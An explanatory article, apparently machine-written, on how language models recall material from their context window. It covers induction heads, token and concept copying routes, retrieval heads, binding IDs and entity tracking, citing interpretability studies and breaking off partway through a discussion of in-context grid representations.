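# Recall from the context window: do language models use what a text says, or repeat its surface?

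## What does it mean for a language model to recall something from its context window?

In-context recall occurs when a language model reproduces or refers to something in its context window, the text it can read while it produces its next word. For example, a chatbot might quote a user's first message an hour later or pick one clause out of a long contract. The same quotation can result from a process that depends on the form and position of the earlier words or from one that depends on their meaning. Recall therefore may not show that the model understood the text, although readers often take it as a sign that it did.

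A text of three sentences is enough to show the difference:

> Marta gave the brass key to Tomas on Monday. On Tuesday Tomas gave it to Ines. Only the brass key opens the cellar.

A model has recalled something from this text if it continues the words "Marta gave the brass key to" with "Tomas", or if it answers "Ines" when a user asks, "Who could open the cellar on Wednesday?" But "Ines" never appears next to "cellar" or "Wednesday" in the text, and a model that can supply "Tomas" may not be able to supply "Ines".

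### Tokens, weights and attention

Language models read and write text in tokens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes tokens as the smallest units of a language model, which can be words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. It estimates that a token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude, so the brass-key story is about 33 tokens long. Anthropic explains in an introductory course that rarer words are split into several tokens, so a model may have to produce several tokens in the right order to repeat an unusual surname.

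The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around it picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

What the model learned before the conversation is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for ordinary users, calls this built-in knowledge "parametric memory" and explains it as a side effect of learning to predict text. The weights may well hold the fact that brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, but the model can find out who has Marta's key only from the context window.

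The model brings earlier information forward through attention. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), presents the transformer as the usual architecture for large language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises the list through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that look up information from earlier positions. A head scores each of those positions for relevance to the current one, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and brings forward information from each position in proportion to its share. In the second sentence of the story, the word "it" doesn't identify anything by itself. A head at that position can give a large share to "key" in the first sentence, and from then on the numbers for "it" carry information about the key. In a standard transformer, information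 can move from an earlier position to a later one only through attention, so every kind of recall depends on it, whether crude or sophisticated.

### The transcript at every turn

*Context windows*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, defines the window as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. The developer's standing instructions, uploaded documents, images and web search results all count towards it. Current Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's lesson for users.

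At every turn of a chat, the application sends the model the whole conversation again, even though the chat looks like an exchange between two parties who each remember what was said. Anthropic explains that the input for each turn contains all the previous history plus the new message, and that the model's reply then becomes part of the next turn's input. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, likewise tells programmers that each request for text is "independent and stateless". It can store a conversation on its own servers so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it, but it still charges for all the earlier tokens as input each time, because the model still reads them.

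van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put the same point as a formula. The model is a function *f* that takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer *a*:

*f*(*p*) → *a*

*f* does not change between calls, so the second answer can depend on the first only if the second prompt includes the first answer.

When a chatbot refers in turn 30 to something from turn 3, it is doing something closer to looking at a page than to remembering. A person would have had to keep the remark in mind through all the turns in between, but the model receives it as part of the input at turn 30, just as it did at turn 4. Anthropic's *Glossary* similarly describes text that the model can "look back on".

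The comparison with a page is imperfect, though. A person can go back to a page with a question in mind and read it differently. A model that works from left to right computes its numbers for turn 3 from that turn and the text before it, without any information about a question that arrives 27 turns later. Later positions can draw on turn 3 only through those numbers. A page also doesn't get harder to read when the book gets longer, but Anthropic warns that a model's accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens rises, which it calls "context rot".

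Chat products also do not always send the full transcript. Van Duijn and colleagues describe supplying a truncated history as standard practice. Some interfaces drop the oldest messages first. Others use compaction. When the window is nearly full, the application has the model summarise the conversation, and the summary replaces the original. Anthropic cautions that the summary may lose details. With some older Claude models, the software also removes the intermediate reasoning that the model wrote in earlier turns.

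Before drawing conclusions from an anecdote about recall, one should find out what was in the context window. If turn 3 of a conversation had dropped out, we can't judge the model's ability to recall from its failure to quote that turn, and any reference to it that seems successful came from a summary or a guess. A chatbot that explains what it was "thinking" at turn 3, after the software has deleted that reasoning, is making up a plausible account.

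### Memory between conversations

Many chatbots also appear to remember their users from one conversation to the next. Usually, software saves some text and puts it into the context window of the next conversation. A developer could in principle fine-tune the model instead, changing its weights with a little further training after each chat, but van Duijn and colleagues judge this too slow for most applications.

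Anthropic's current documentation confirms this for the company's own products. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the Claude app saves individual topics while the user chats and carries them into new conversations. The company's lesson for users explains that the app quietly inserts the saved note into the context before the user's first message. The app can also search old chats on request using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages in a store of text and supplies them to the model.

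According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a tool for programmers, each session begins with a fresh context window. The tool then loads the programmer's instruction files and an index of notes that Claude wrote for itself in earlier sessions. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The detailed notes are in separate files, and their contents enter the context window only if the model opens those files during the session.

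OpenAI's account is less specific about the mechanics but suggests the same thing. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, much as it does with a user's custom instructions. OpenAI introduced a new version in 2026, and its *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many old chats and writes up what seems worth keeping, to give later chats context.

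A greeting that mentions the user's dog is therefore also recall from the window, although the user has usually not seen the text that the model is reading. Anthropic notes that the window in Claude Code includes material that never appears on the programmer's screen. Such references probably seem uncanny partly because the user hasn't seen the text they come from.

### Two explanations of recall

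A model has access to the text in its context window, but that doesn't tell us how it uses the text. Recall might depend on the form and position of earlier words (surface pattern completion) or on what the text says (use of content). These definitions are of little use until we ask what we would expect to observe under each explanation.

If a language model recalls by completing surface patterns, its recall should get worse when a user asks about the brass-key story in words that do not occur in it, because the model has less to match. If it uses the content, its recall should hold up despite the rewording. A second test is to change a fact in the story while keeping nearly all of the wording. A model that follows the wording will tend to give the old answer, or one that fits the phrasing but not the facts, whereas a model that uses the content will give a new answer wherever the changed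 fact matters.

Both explanations predict "Tomas" after "Marta gave the brass key to", so this completion is poor evidence for either. The same words appear earlier in the text, followed by "Tomas", and components known as induction heads can find that earlier occurrence and copy what came next. This copying doesn't require any information about keys or giving, and it would work equally well on a sentence of invented words.

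The question about Wednesday is harder, because the word "Wednesday" is not in the story and the sentence about the cellar names nobody. To work out the answer from the content, a model has to connect "it" with the brass key, follow the key from Marta to Tomas and from Tomas to Ines, assume that Ines still had it a day later, and combine this with the statement that no other key opens the cellar. But a model could also answer correctly out of a habit of giving the last name in the text, which is "Ines". A single correct answer cannot rule this out, so serious tests use variants of a story in which the shortcut and the facts lead to different answers.

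Both explanations can be true of the same answer. A model may find the right sentence because it shares words with the question, and then use what the sentence says. Both are also matters of degree. A model may recall a fact when a word is replaced with a synonym but not when the whole sentence is thoroughly paraphrased, or track the key through two handovers but not twenty. So it makes more sense to ask how much rewording a model can handle, and how many changes of fact it can follow, than to judge the model as a whole.

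### Four achievements

People use "recall" for at least four things a model might do with a text, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The least demanding form of recall is to repeat a phrase, as in the completion with "Tomas". A model can also find a passage by its meaning. If the user asks, "What unlocks the basement?", the relevant sentence is "Only the brass key opens the cellar", which shares only the word "the" with the question. To find it, the model has to connect "unlocks" with "opens" and "basement" with "cellar". It can then return the sentence as it stands, without inferring anything from it.

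Drawing a consequence means producing something that the text implies but does not state, such as who could open the cellar on Wednesday. Much of what impresses people in conversation is only namechecking, which means mentioning an earlier name, phrase or fact without drawing a consequence from it. "Marta's brass key sounds important!" is a namecheck, and it would sound just as attentive whatever the key opened.

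One of the sample replies OpenAI uses to advertise ChatGPT's memory both repeats stored facts and uses one. A user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and the reply opens by listing the user's known preferences. If it had stopped there or continued with a generic itinerary, it would only have repeated them. But it later recommends restaurants with reservations over the city's food halls for the first night because the user dislikes cramped seating, so a stored fact changes the advice. OpenAI chose the example to promote a product, so it illustrates the distinction but doesn't show how often ChatGPT uses stored facts this way.

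A model can fail to draw a consequence even when every sentence it needs is in its context window. Who holds the key is a simple example of what computer scientists call state, a value that changes as events occur. Van Duijn and colleagues report that language models do poorly on problems where they must keep track of state. For example, models that play a board game against themselves may let pieces vanish or appear between moves, and justify the impossible move in fluent prose. Most of the experiments behind this finding date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

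The fourth achievement is to revise a conclusion when a fact changes. Suppose the user adds, "Correction: Tomas gave it to Ines on Thursday, not Tuesday." The person who could open the cellar on Wednesday is now Tomas. The original sentence, with "Tuesday" in it, is still in the window, so the model has to use the later statement instead. It also has to keep the facts that the correction doesn't affect. The brass key is still the only one that opens the cellar, and Ines still has it by Friday.

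A memory feature can make a chat model appear to revise outdated information when other software has made the revision. For example, after a user's trip ends, OpenAI's background process changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. The chat model later reads only the new note, so it has no conflict to resolve.

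## How does a model copy or refer back to earlier text?

Language models copy earlier text with several kinds of attention heads. Researchers have identified these heads by recording which tokens they attend to and by disabling them. Some heads copy one token at a time, regardless of meaning, while others copy the meaning of a whole word.

### The induction circuit

The words "brass key" occur twice in the story about Marta, first in the opening sentence and again in "Only the brass key opens the cellar". A model that has read as far as "Only the brass" can therefore predict "key" by copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how this works and write the pattern as

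[A][B] … [A] → [B]

If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model gives B a higher probability when A appears again. Two attention heads in different layers produce this behaviour. Suppose a text contains "brass key" and later repeats "brass". A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information from each token to the next, so the numbers at the first "key" encode that "brass" came just before it. At the second "brass", an induction head in a later layer attends mostly to the first "key" because of this encoded information. It copies the identity of that token forward, which raises the probability of "key" as the next word.

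A single head could not do this. It scores an earlier position by comparing the information there with the information at the current position, and the token "key" does not itself indicate that "brass" came before it. An earlier layer has to add that information, so standard one-layer models don't form induction heads.

The circuit works for any tokens A and B. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice. At each token in the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. A random sequence has no grammar or meaning, so the model can predict the second copy only by matching it with the first.

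However, matching a single token is not enough to complete "Marta gave the brass key to". In the story, "to" occurs before both "Tomas" and "Ines", so a head that matched only "to" would promote both names. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* that some induction heads can choose between such continuations. They gave small Qwen models random tokens arranged in repeating chunks, so that the right successor of a token depended on the chunk it was in. Induction heads in early layers spread their attention over all the tokens that had followed the current one earlier. Some in later layers came to favour the successors from the right chunk as the sequence went on.

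These later heads rely on earlier heads that pass along information about preceding tokens. When Saanum and colleagues disabled one such earlier head, the induction head they examined in the next layer still attended to successors of the current token, but it lost almost all of its ability to pick the right ones.

They also tried an English example. The text mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate bridge, and then says that after seeing the Alamo, the writer realised how much he liked "San ...". A late induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally. The late head seems to use the content, but matching a longer stretch of wording might be enough, because "Alamo" is close to "Antonio" in the text. Similarly, matching "brass key to" instead of just "to" would be enough to find "Tomas".

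### Evidence from small and large models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do much more than repeat phrases and account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th.

For small models, the researchers had causal evidence from ablation, which means disabling a component to see which abilities depend on it. In models with only a few layers of attention heads and no other types of layer, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had the other standard layers, ablation showed that induction heads contributed, but the researchers considered the evidence that these heads contributed the majority only suggestive.

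Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Their evidence for these models was mainly about timing. Early in training, between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth token, induction heads appeared and the measure of in-context learning jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error. They acknowledge that this timing doesn't show that induction heads caused the jump, and suggest that other mechanisms that combine heads might form in large models at the same moment.

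They also found heads in the largest model that copied random tokens and also did something more abstract. One helped translate between English, French and German. As the model worked through a sentence, the head attended to the words in the earlier version that corresponded to what should come next. So the same head may sometimes match similar items instead of identical ones, although a few chosen examples can't show how common this is.

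### What comes after a repeated word

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ran ablations on larger models, using an experiment based on free recall, a psychology task in which people study a list and then name the items in any order. After naming one item, people tend to name one of its neighbours on the list, most often the one after it but quite often the one before.

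The researchers gave models 500 common English words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. They recorded the probability each model gave each of the other words as the next token, and averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles so that associations between particular words would cancel out. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

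In five of the eight versions, the probability peaked at the word that had come right after the repeated word. The word before it and those further along stayed near the baseline, so the models showed no sign of favouring other nearby words, as people do in recall. Base Mistral tended to produce the repeated word again, and Llama's probabilities were nearly flat. Even the peaks were low, at about 7 per cent for base Gemma and less than 0.2 per cent for base Qwen.

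Bajaj and colleagues then disabled the 100 heads that scored highest on a test of induction like the one with repeated random tokens. The probability of the following word fell from about 4 per cent to 1.4 per cent in instruction-tuned Mistral, and from 7 per cent to 0.2 per cent in base Gemma. For comparison, they disabled 100 heads chosen at random from outside the top 300. This usually raised the probability, to 6.9 per cent in instruction-tuned Mistral, perhaps because some of the other heads normally suppress copying. The exception was base Gemma, whose peak fell to 0.5 per cent, so the comparison is least convincing in the model with the highest peak.

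In a more practical test, the prompt contained examples of a list of 14 letters followed by a copy, and the models had to copy a new list. The intact instruction-tuned Llama gave the correct next letter a probability of 0.98. Disabling 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while disabling 50 random heads reduced it to 0.90. The difference at 50 heads was even larger for the instruction-tuned Qwen. At 100 heads, however, disabling random heads did more damage than disabling induction heads. Disabling that many heads probably damages more than the model's ability to copy.

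These experiments partly fill the gap that Olsson and colleagues left. They support the narrower claim that, in models of this size, induction heads matter for repeating things in order. They don't test whether the heads also account for most of what a model learns from a text.

### Two routes for copying

A token-by-token mechanism seems poorly suited to some uses of earlier text, such as translation. A model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and may split the French for "potatoes" into four tokens but the English into two. A head that copies the next token has no obvious way to translate between the French and the English.

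*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models have a parallel route made up of concept induction heads, which carry forward the meaning of a whole word or name. The idea comes from research on reading. Some people with brain injuries can no longer read a word letter by letter but can still access its meaning, and one patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

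The researchers found the heads on each route with activation patching, copying internal values from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Their clean prompt contained random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then the same random tokens and the first token of the name. In the corrupted version, they replaced everything before the repeat with other random tokens, so the model could no longer copy the rest of the name.

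They then took the output of one head in the clean run, at the position just before the name was due to begin again, and put it into the corrupted run at the same position. If the name is "waxwing", an ordinary induction head at this position should promote "w". Feucht and colleagues instead measured the probability of "ax", the token after that. A head that makes "ax" more likely one step ahead of time is probably carrying information about the whole word. With *c*₂ as the second token of a name, the concept copying score of a head is the average over 1,024 names of

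*P*(*c*₂ with the head patched) − *P*(*c*₂ without patching)

For the token copying score, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the rise in probability of the next token, *r*₁.

The researchers scored every head in four open models of similar size, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Few heads ranked highly on both scores, and the token heads and concept heads attended to different places. If the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window", which they were about to copy, while the concept heads attended to "ane", which completed the word. The concept heads do not appear to be merely copying several tokens at a time. When the researchers looked for heads that promoted the second of two random tokens, the largest effects were at least three times smaller than the largest effects for names.

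In the main experiment, Feucht and colleagues gave the model a list of ten numbered words and then a second list of their counterparts, such as English translations, with the last one left for the model to supply. In other versions the counterpart was a synonym, an antonym, the same word in capitals, or the same word unchanged. One task used random tokens instead of words. The researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind in turn by replacing their output with its average over ordinary documents. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows.

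| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Still works |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |
| Changing to capitals | Still works | Still works |
| Translation | Still works | Much worse |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Still works | Much worse |

The damage is selective in both directions, which is much stronger evidence for separate routes than either half of the result would be alone. Random tokens are harder to copy without token heads but no harder without concept heads, so translation being the harder task can't explain the whole pattern. It could have explained the result if only translation had suffered.

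Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase text it should have copied. Given a long literary sentence to repeat, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" and dropped a phrase, but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a loop in a short program as a more compact expression that did the same thing.

The separation is less clean in some of the other models. In OLMo, disabling concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia, disabling token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, which should have survived according to the theory. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that Pythia's two routes may still be partly fused because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for each of the others. Four models are too few to tell whether that is the reason.

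Another experiment supports the claim that concept heads carry meaning. The researchers took the output of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so the heads' output wasn't tied to the word's spelling in Spanish or Italian.

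### Training without a reward for copying

Concept heads might still depend on token copying in another way, if a model has to learn to repeat tokens before it can learn anything more abstract from its context. The timing in the 2022 study seemed to suggest this. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested it in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by interfering with training.

Training normally adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Şahin and colleagues skipped this adjustment for the second token of any adjacent pair that had already appeared in the window. In the brass-key story, they would skip it for the second "key" because "brass key" has appeared before. The word stays in the model's input, but the weights are not adjusted to predict it. They called the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It excluded almost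 a third of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the adjustment.

The resulting HAPAX model, with a billion parameters, had fewer and weaker induction heads than a model with ordinary training, and its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower. Having fewer tokens in the training loss does not by itself explain the drop. Part of the way through training, the HAPAX model scored 13.3 per cent at repetition, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 93.5 per cent for a model whose loss left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

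HAPAX also did worse on most tasks in which the answer appears in the prompt. The researchers then tried 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", it should continue with "Cairo". Average accuracy was 19.5 per cent for HAPAX and 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. But some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, HAPAX scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. Part of the ordinary model's earlier score had come from copying answers from the examples.

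Şahin and colleagues also re-examined the measure behind the 2022 hypothesis, the difference in error between the 50th and 500th tokens. In their ordinary model, this measure improved suddenly, as in the earlier work, but the sudden improvement disappeared when they left out tokens that the model could predict by copying. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw in large models probably came largely from a better ability to repeat text, and it is weak evidence that induction heads underlie the rest of in-context learning.

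The study's models were small, most results came from one training run per condition, and accuracy was low in both conditions. HAPAX weakened induction heads but didn't eliminate them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pick up a task from its context with much less copying. It doesn't show that the model can use facts it has just read, because "Cairo" comes from the weights and the examples only indicate what kind of answer to give.

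### Retrieval heads

To answer a question about a long document, a model often has to find one passage, and the question may not repeat the words just before the answer. Researchers study this with needle tests, which hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used such tests in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* to look for the attention heads responsible.

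Wu and colleagues gave a head credit for a token if, when the model produced that token, the head was attending most strongly to the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens for which it got credit. They averaged the score over about 600 trials per model and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In all the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models they examined, only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified. Versions of a model trained further, for chat or for longer documents, largely used the same retrieval heads as the original.

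One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. When the researchers disabled some of the retrieval heads, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. When they disabled all of them, its answer was the Golden Gate Bridge, which was fluent and plausible but did not come from the hidden sentence. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had much less effect.

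Outside the needle test, disabling the heads reduced a Mistral model's scores on questions about recent news articles. It also harmed the model's written reasoning, which requires referring back to the question and to its own earlier steps. Disabling the heads made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

Retrieval heads probably overlap with induction heads. Once a model has written the first few words of the hidden sentence, a plain induction head can supply the rest. But induction doesn't explain how the model gets from the question to the right sentence.

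The retrieval score is poorly suited to answering that, because it rewards only exact copying. If the model had recommended "lunch outdoors", a head that had found the right sentence would have received no credit. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score may miss heads that retrieve by meaning, and instead selects heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant text. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes "contextual heads" that control how the model distributes its attention overall. In a small Llama model, only 5 of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. Which heads count as "finding" a passage therefore depends a good deal on the test.

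Engineers have nonetheless put retrieval heads to use. According to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), some systems save memory by giving only these heads access to the full context, while the other heads attend to nearby text. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) targets retrieval heads in training, and *DySCO* (2026) uses query-focused retrieval heads to help a model with long texts as it writes its answer.

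### What a verbatim echo can show

Suppose a user types "Only the brass key opens the cellar" and a chatbot repeats it word for word an hour later. The model is unlikely to have produced such an unusual sentence from its weights alone, so the repetition is good evidence that the text was still in the context window and that the model retrieved it.

A correct quotation is weak evidence of how a model copied the text. Llama-2-7b could still copy English words after losing the top attention heads on either the token route or the meaning route, so we should expect a correct copy whichever route the model used. An intact model may well use both at once. Copying a long string of random characters would be more informative, since it seems to require the token route, but people rarely want a chatbot to do that.

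A paraphrase is better evidence that meaning is involved, but it can still lose part of the original's meaning. In the literary sentence that Feucht and colleagues used, the narrator rereads his own comments on a poet's lines. With its token heads disabled, OLMo-2-7b wrote that he had read the lines again. This paraphrase is grammatical and close in vocabulary, but it gets wrong what the narrator was reading. To avoid this kind of mistake, a model needs binding, the ability to track which property or object belongs to which entity. Neither of the two copying scores measures binding.

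## Does a model keep track of what the text says is true?

In the brass-key story, binding means linking each person to what that person holds, and updating the link when the key changes hands. Neither copying route is enough for this, because a model could bring forward everything it has on "Marta", "Tomas", "Ines" and "brass key" and still have no information about who holds the key.

The problem is easier to see when several people hold similar things:

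> Marta has the brass key, Tomas has the iron key, Ines has the copper key and Pavel has the silver key.

If a user asks which key Tomas has, all four keys are plausible answers, and the one mentioned closest to the question is wrong. The model needs some record that links "Tomas" to "iron".

### Labels that link two words

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model marks the two members of a pair with matching labels, called binding IDs. Each ID consists of two vectors (lists of numbers), one in the model's representation of the person and one in its representation of the object. The vectors for Marta and the brass key match, as do those for Tomas and the iron key.

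Researchers test this by swapping two people's labels inside the model without changing the text. If they swap Marta's label with Tomas's, the model should answer "iron" when asked about Marta's key. *The Lookback Mechanism*, a set of explanatory notes on this research, describes the model giving the swapped attribute in this test. If the labels were only a by-product of reading the text, swapping them would not have changed the answer.

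Feng and Steinhardt found that randomly chosen vectors didn't work as labels, but points on the line through two working vectors, either between or beyond them, often did. The models could reliably tell distant labels apart but had trouble with close ones. The labels therefore seem to be more like points on a scale than separate names, and a model may mix up two pairs whose labels are similar. These experiments used Pythia and LLaMA models, which are now several generations old.

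### Looking back for the answer

Matching labels don't explain how a model gets from "Marta" in a question to "brass" in its answer. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2025) called the mechanism a lookback in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. According to *The Lookback Mechanism*, it works like a pointer in a computer program. The model stores a reference, the address, with the tokens for the brass key. When it processes the question about Marta, it forms a matching reference, the pointer, at that later position. An attention head then attends from the pointer to the token with the matching address and brings the information there to the later position.

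Prakash and colleagues studied how a model handles stories in which characters hold beliefs. When asked what a character thinks, the model looks up a link it formed earlier in the passage. It also labels whether one character can see what another is doing, and looks up that label in the same way.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested what a model's internal state contains when the model retrieves information from earlier in the text. They used short texts that described objects in numbered boxes and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". For each text, they wrote a second one with different objects and the phrases in a different order. They then ran the model on the first text, replacing its internal state at the final "the" with the state from the same point in the second.

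Copying CodeLlama-13B's middle-layer state from the second text to the first could make the model name the object in the first text that stood in the same position as the second text's answer. If the copied state had contained the object's identity, the model would have named an object from the second text instead. So the middle layers held something like "the third object in the list", and the model looked up the object itself only in later layers.

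### Position, word or direct pointer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) proposes two ways a model can find the right pair besides using its position. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the pair that contains the word in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer.

The three mechanisms predict different answers when researchers copy the model's internal state from one text to another. Suppose the model is reading the sentence about the four keys, and the question is which one Pavel has. The state comes from a run on this text, where the question is about Marta:

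> Tomas has the copper key, Ines has the brass key, Marta has the iron key and Pavel has the silver key.

| What the copied state contains | Predicted answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| A position: the third pair | Copper, because Ines comes third |
| A word: the pair with "Marta" | Brass |
| A pointer to "iron" | Iron |
| Nothing relevant | Silver, the correct answer for Pavel |

The reflexive mechanism fails if the answer is not in the new text. For example, a pointer to "iron" would retrieve nothing from a story with no iron key.

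Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that models rely on position. Tang and colleagues summarise newer findings that models combine at least these three mechanisms, in proportions that vary with the context, and that position works best for pairs near the beginning or end. This could explain why a model may confuse the middle items of a long list even when it gets the first and last ones right.

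The model assigns labels such as "third pair" afresh for each new text, based on the order of the pairs in the sentence. If the writer moves Marta and her brass key to the end of the list, the pair gets a different label, and a question about Marta can still lead to "brass". The labels' dependence on order may look like evidence for surface pattern completion, but the mechanism uses the form of the text to keep a record of something the text says, so the two explanations are hard to separate at this level.

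### When the facts change

These experiments mostly concern facts that stay the same, but the brass key moves from Marta to Tomas and then to Ines. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) tested whether models can follow such changes, using objects in boxes. Of the models they compared (Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), only the GPT-3.5 models could track the objects. Those models had been trained on large amounts of computer code, in which variables constantly change value.

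Tang and colleagues used the same test to examine how later models keep track of what a text says is true. A typical text describes the contents of seven boxes and then a series of changes. For instance, Box 1 starts with a peach. The text then says that a watch goes into Box 1, a jar comes out of Box 2, and an apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1. The model should then list the peach, the watch and the apple as the contents of Box 1.

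A model might update a record of all the boxes after every sentence, or it might collect the relevant statements only when a question arrives. To find out which, Tang and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. One set was trained to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the question. They applied both at the last token before the answer.

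In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the whole arrangement were right less than 30 per cent of the time about objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The probes for the box in question were right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A third set detected with high accuracy whether the text had mentioned an object at all. The model therefore seemed to have a list of the objects mentioned that wasn't organised by box.

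The researchers also looked for signs that the model worked through the changes one after another in successive layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. They found no such order, and the model appeared to gather the relevant statements all at once.

A failed probe is not conclusive, because the model may store the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a model reading the brass-key story has recorded "Ines has the key" by the end of the second sentence. It may combine the two handovers only when someone asks about Wednesday, and it would answer "Ines" in either case.

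A model that gathers everything at the end needs some way to exclude what is no longer true. Tang and colleagues found that when the text says an object was removed from a box, the model marks the object with a tag that makes it a less likely answer. The tag affects answers about every box, not only the one the object left. This works if the object is gone for good, but we would expect mistakes if a jar leaves Box 2 and the question is about another box that does contain a jar. The researchers used this mechanism to predict several kinds of mistake that existing tests had missed, then confirmed them in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag inside the model partly fixed the problem, which is good evidence that the tag contributes to the mistakes.

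Transformers can learn to handle changes more systematically. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a sequence of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two tracking mechanisms. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models did not do this because every sentence about the boxes names the object that moves. A model can often answer by finding the sentences that mention the right box, so it has little need to compute what the boxes contained at each step.

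### Information that a model has but does not use

Probes have a second weakness, which matters more for claims about understanding. A successful probe shows only that a classifier can read the information, and the model's later steps may never use it. By contrast, when researchers exchange two binding labels and the answer changes, they know that the model uses the labels.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable if it causally affects the model's response, and inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it for tasks other than the one in which it arose. The same representation can therefore be inert in one task but not in another.

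To study this, the researchers needed facts that a model could not have learned in training. They placed common, unrelated words on a hidden grid of four by four or five by five, and generated a text by moving at random from one word to a neighbouring one. The model reads only this list of words, in which neighbours on the grid keep appearing next to each other. In a simpler version, 16 or 25 words stand in a line, and the model reads pairs of neighbours.

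As the list gets longer, the model's representations of the words come to mirror the grid. Park and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, and Lepori and colleagues reproduced it in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b. They averaged the representation of each word over a stretch of 50 words and used two measures. If *h*ᵢ is the representation of word *i*, the first measure is

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² ÷ Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

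where *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if two words are neighbours and 0 if they are not. This number, the normalised Dirichlet energy, falls as the representations of neighbours become more alike. The second measure is the correlation between the distance separating two representations and the number of steps between the two words on the grid. It rises as the internal arrangement comes to resemble the real one.

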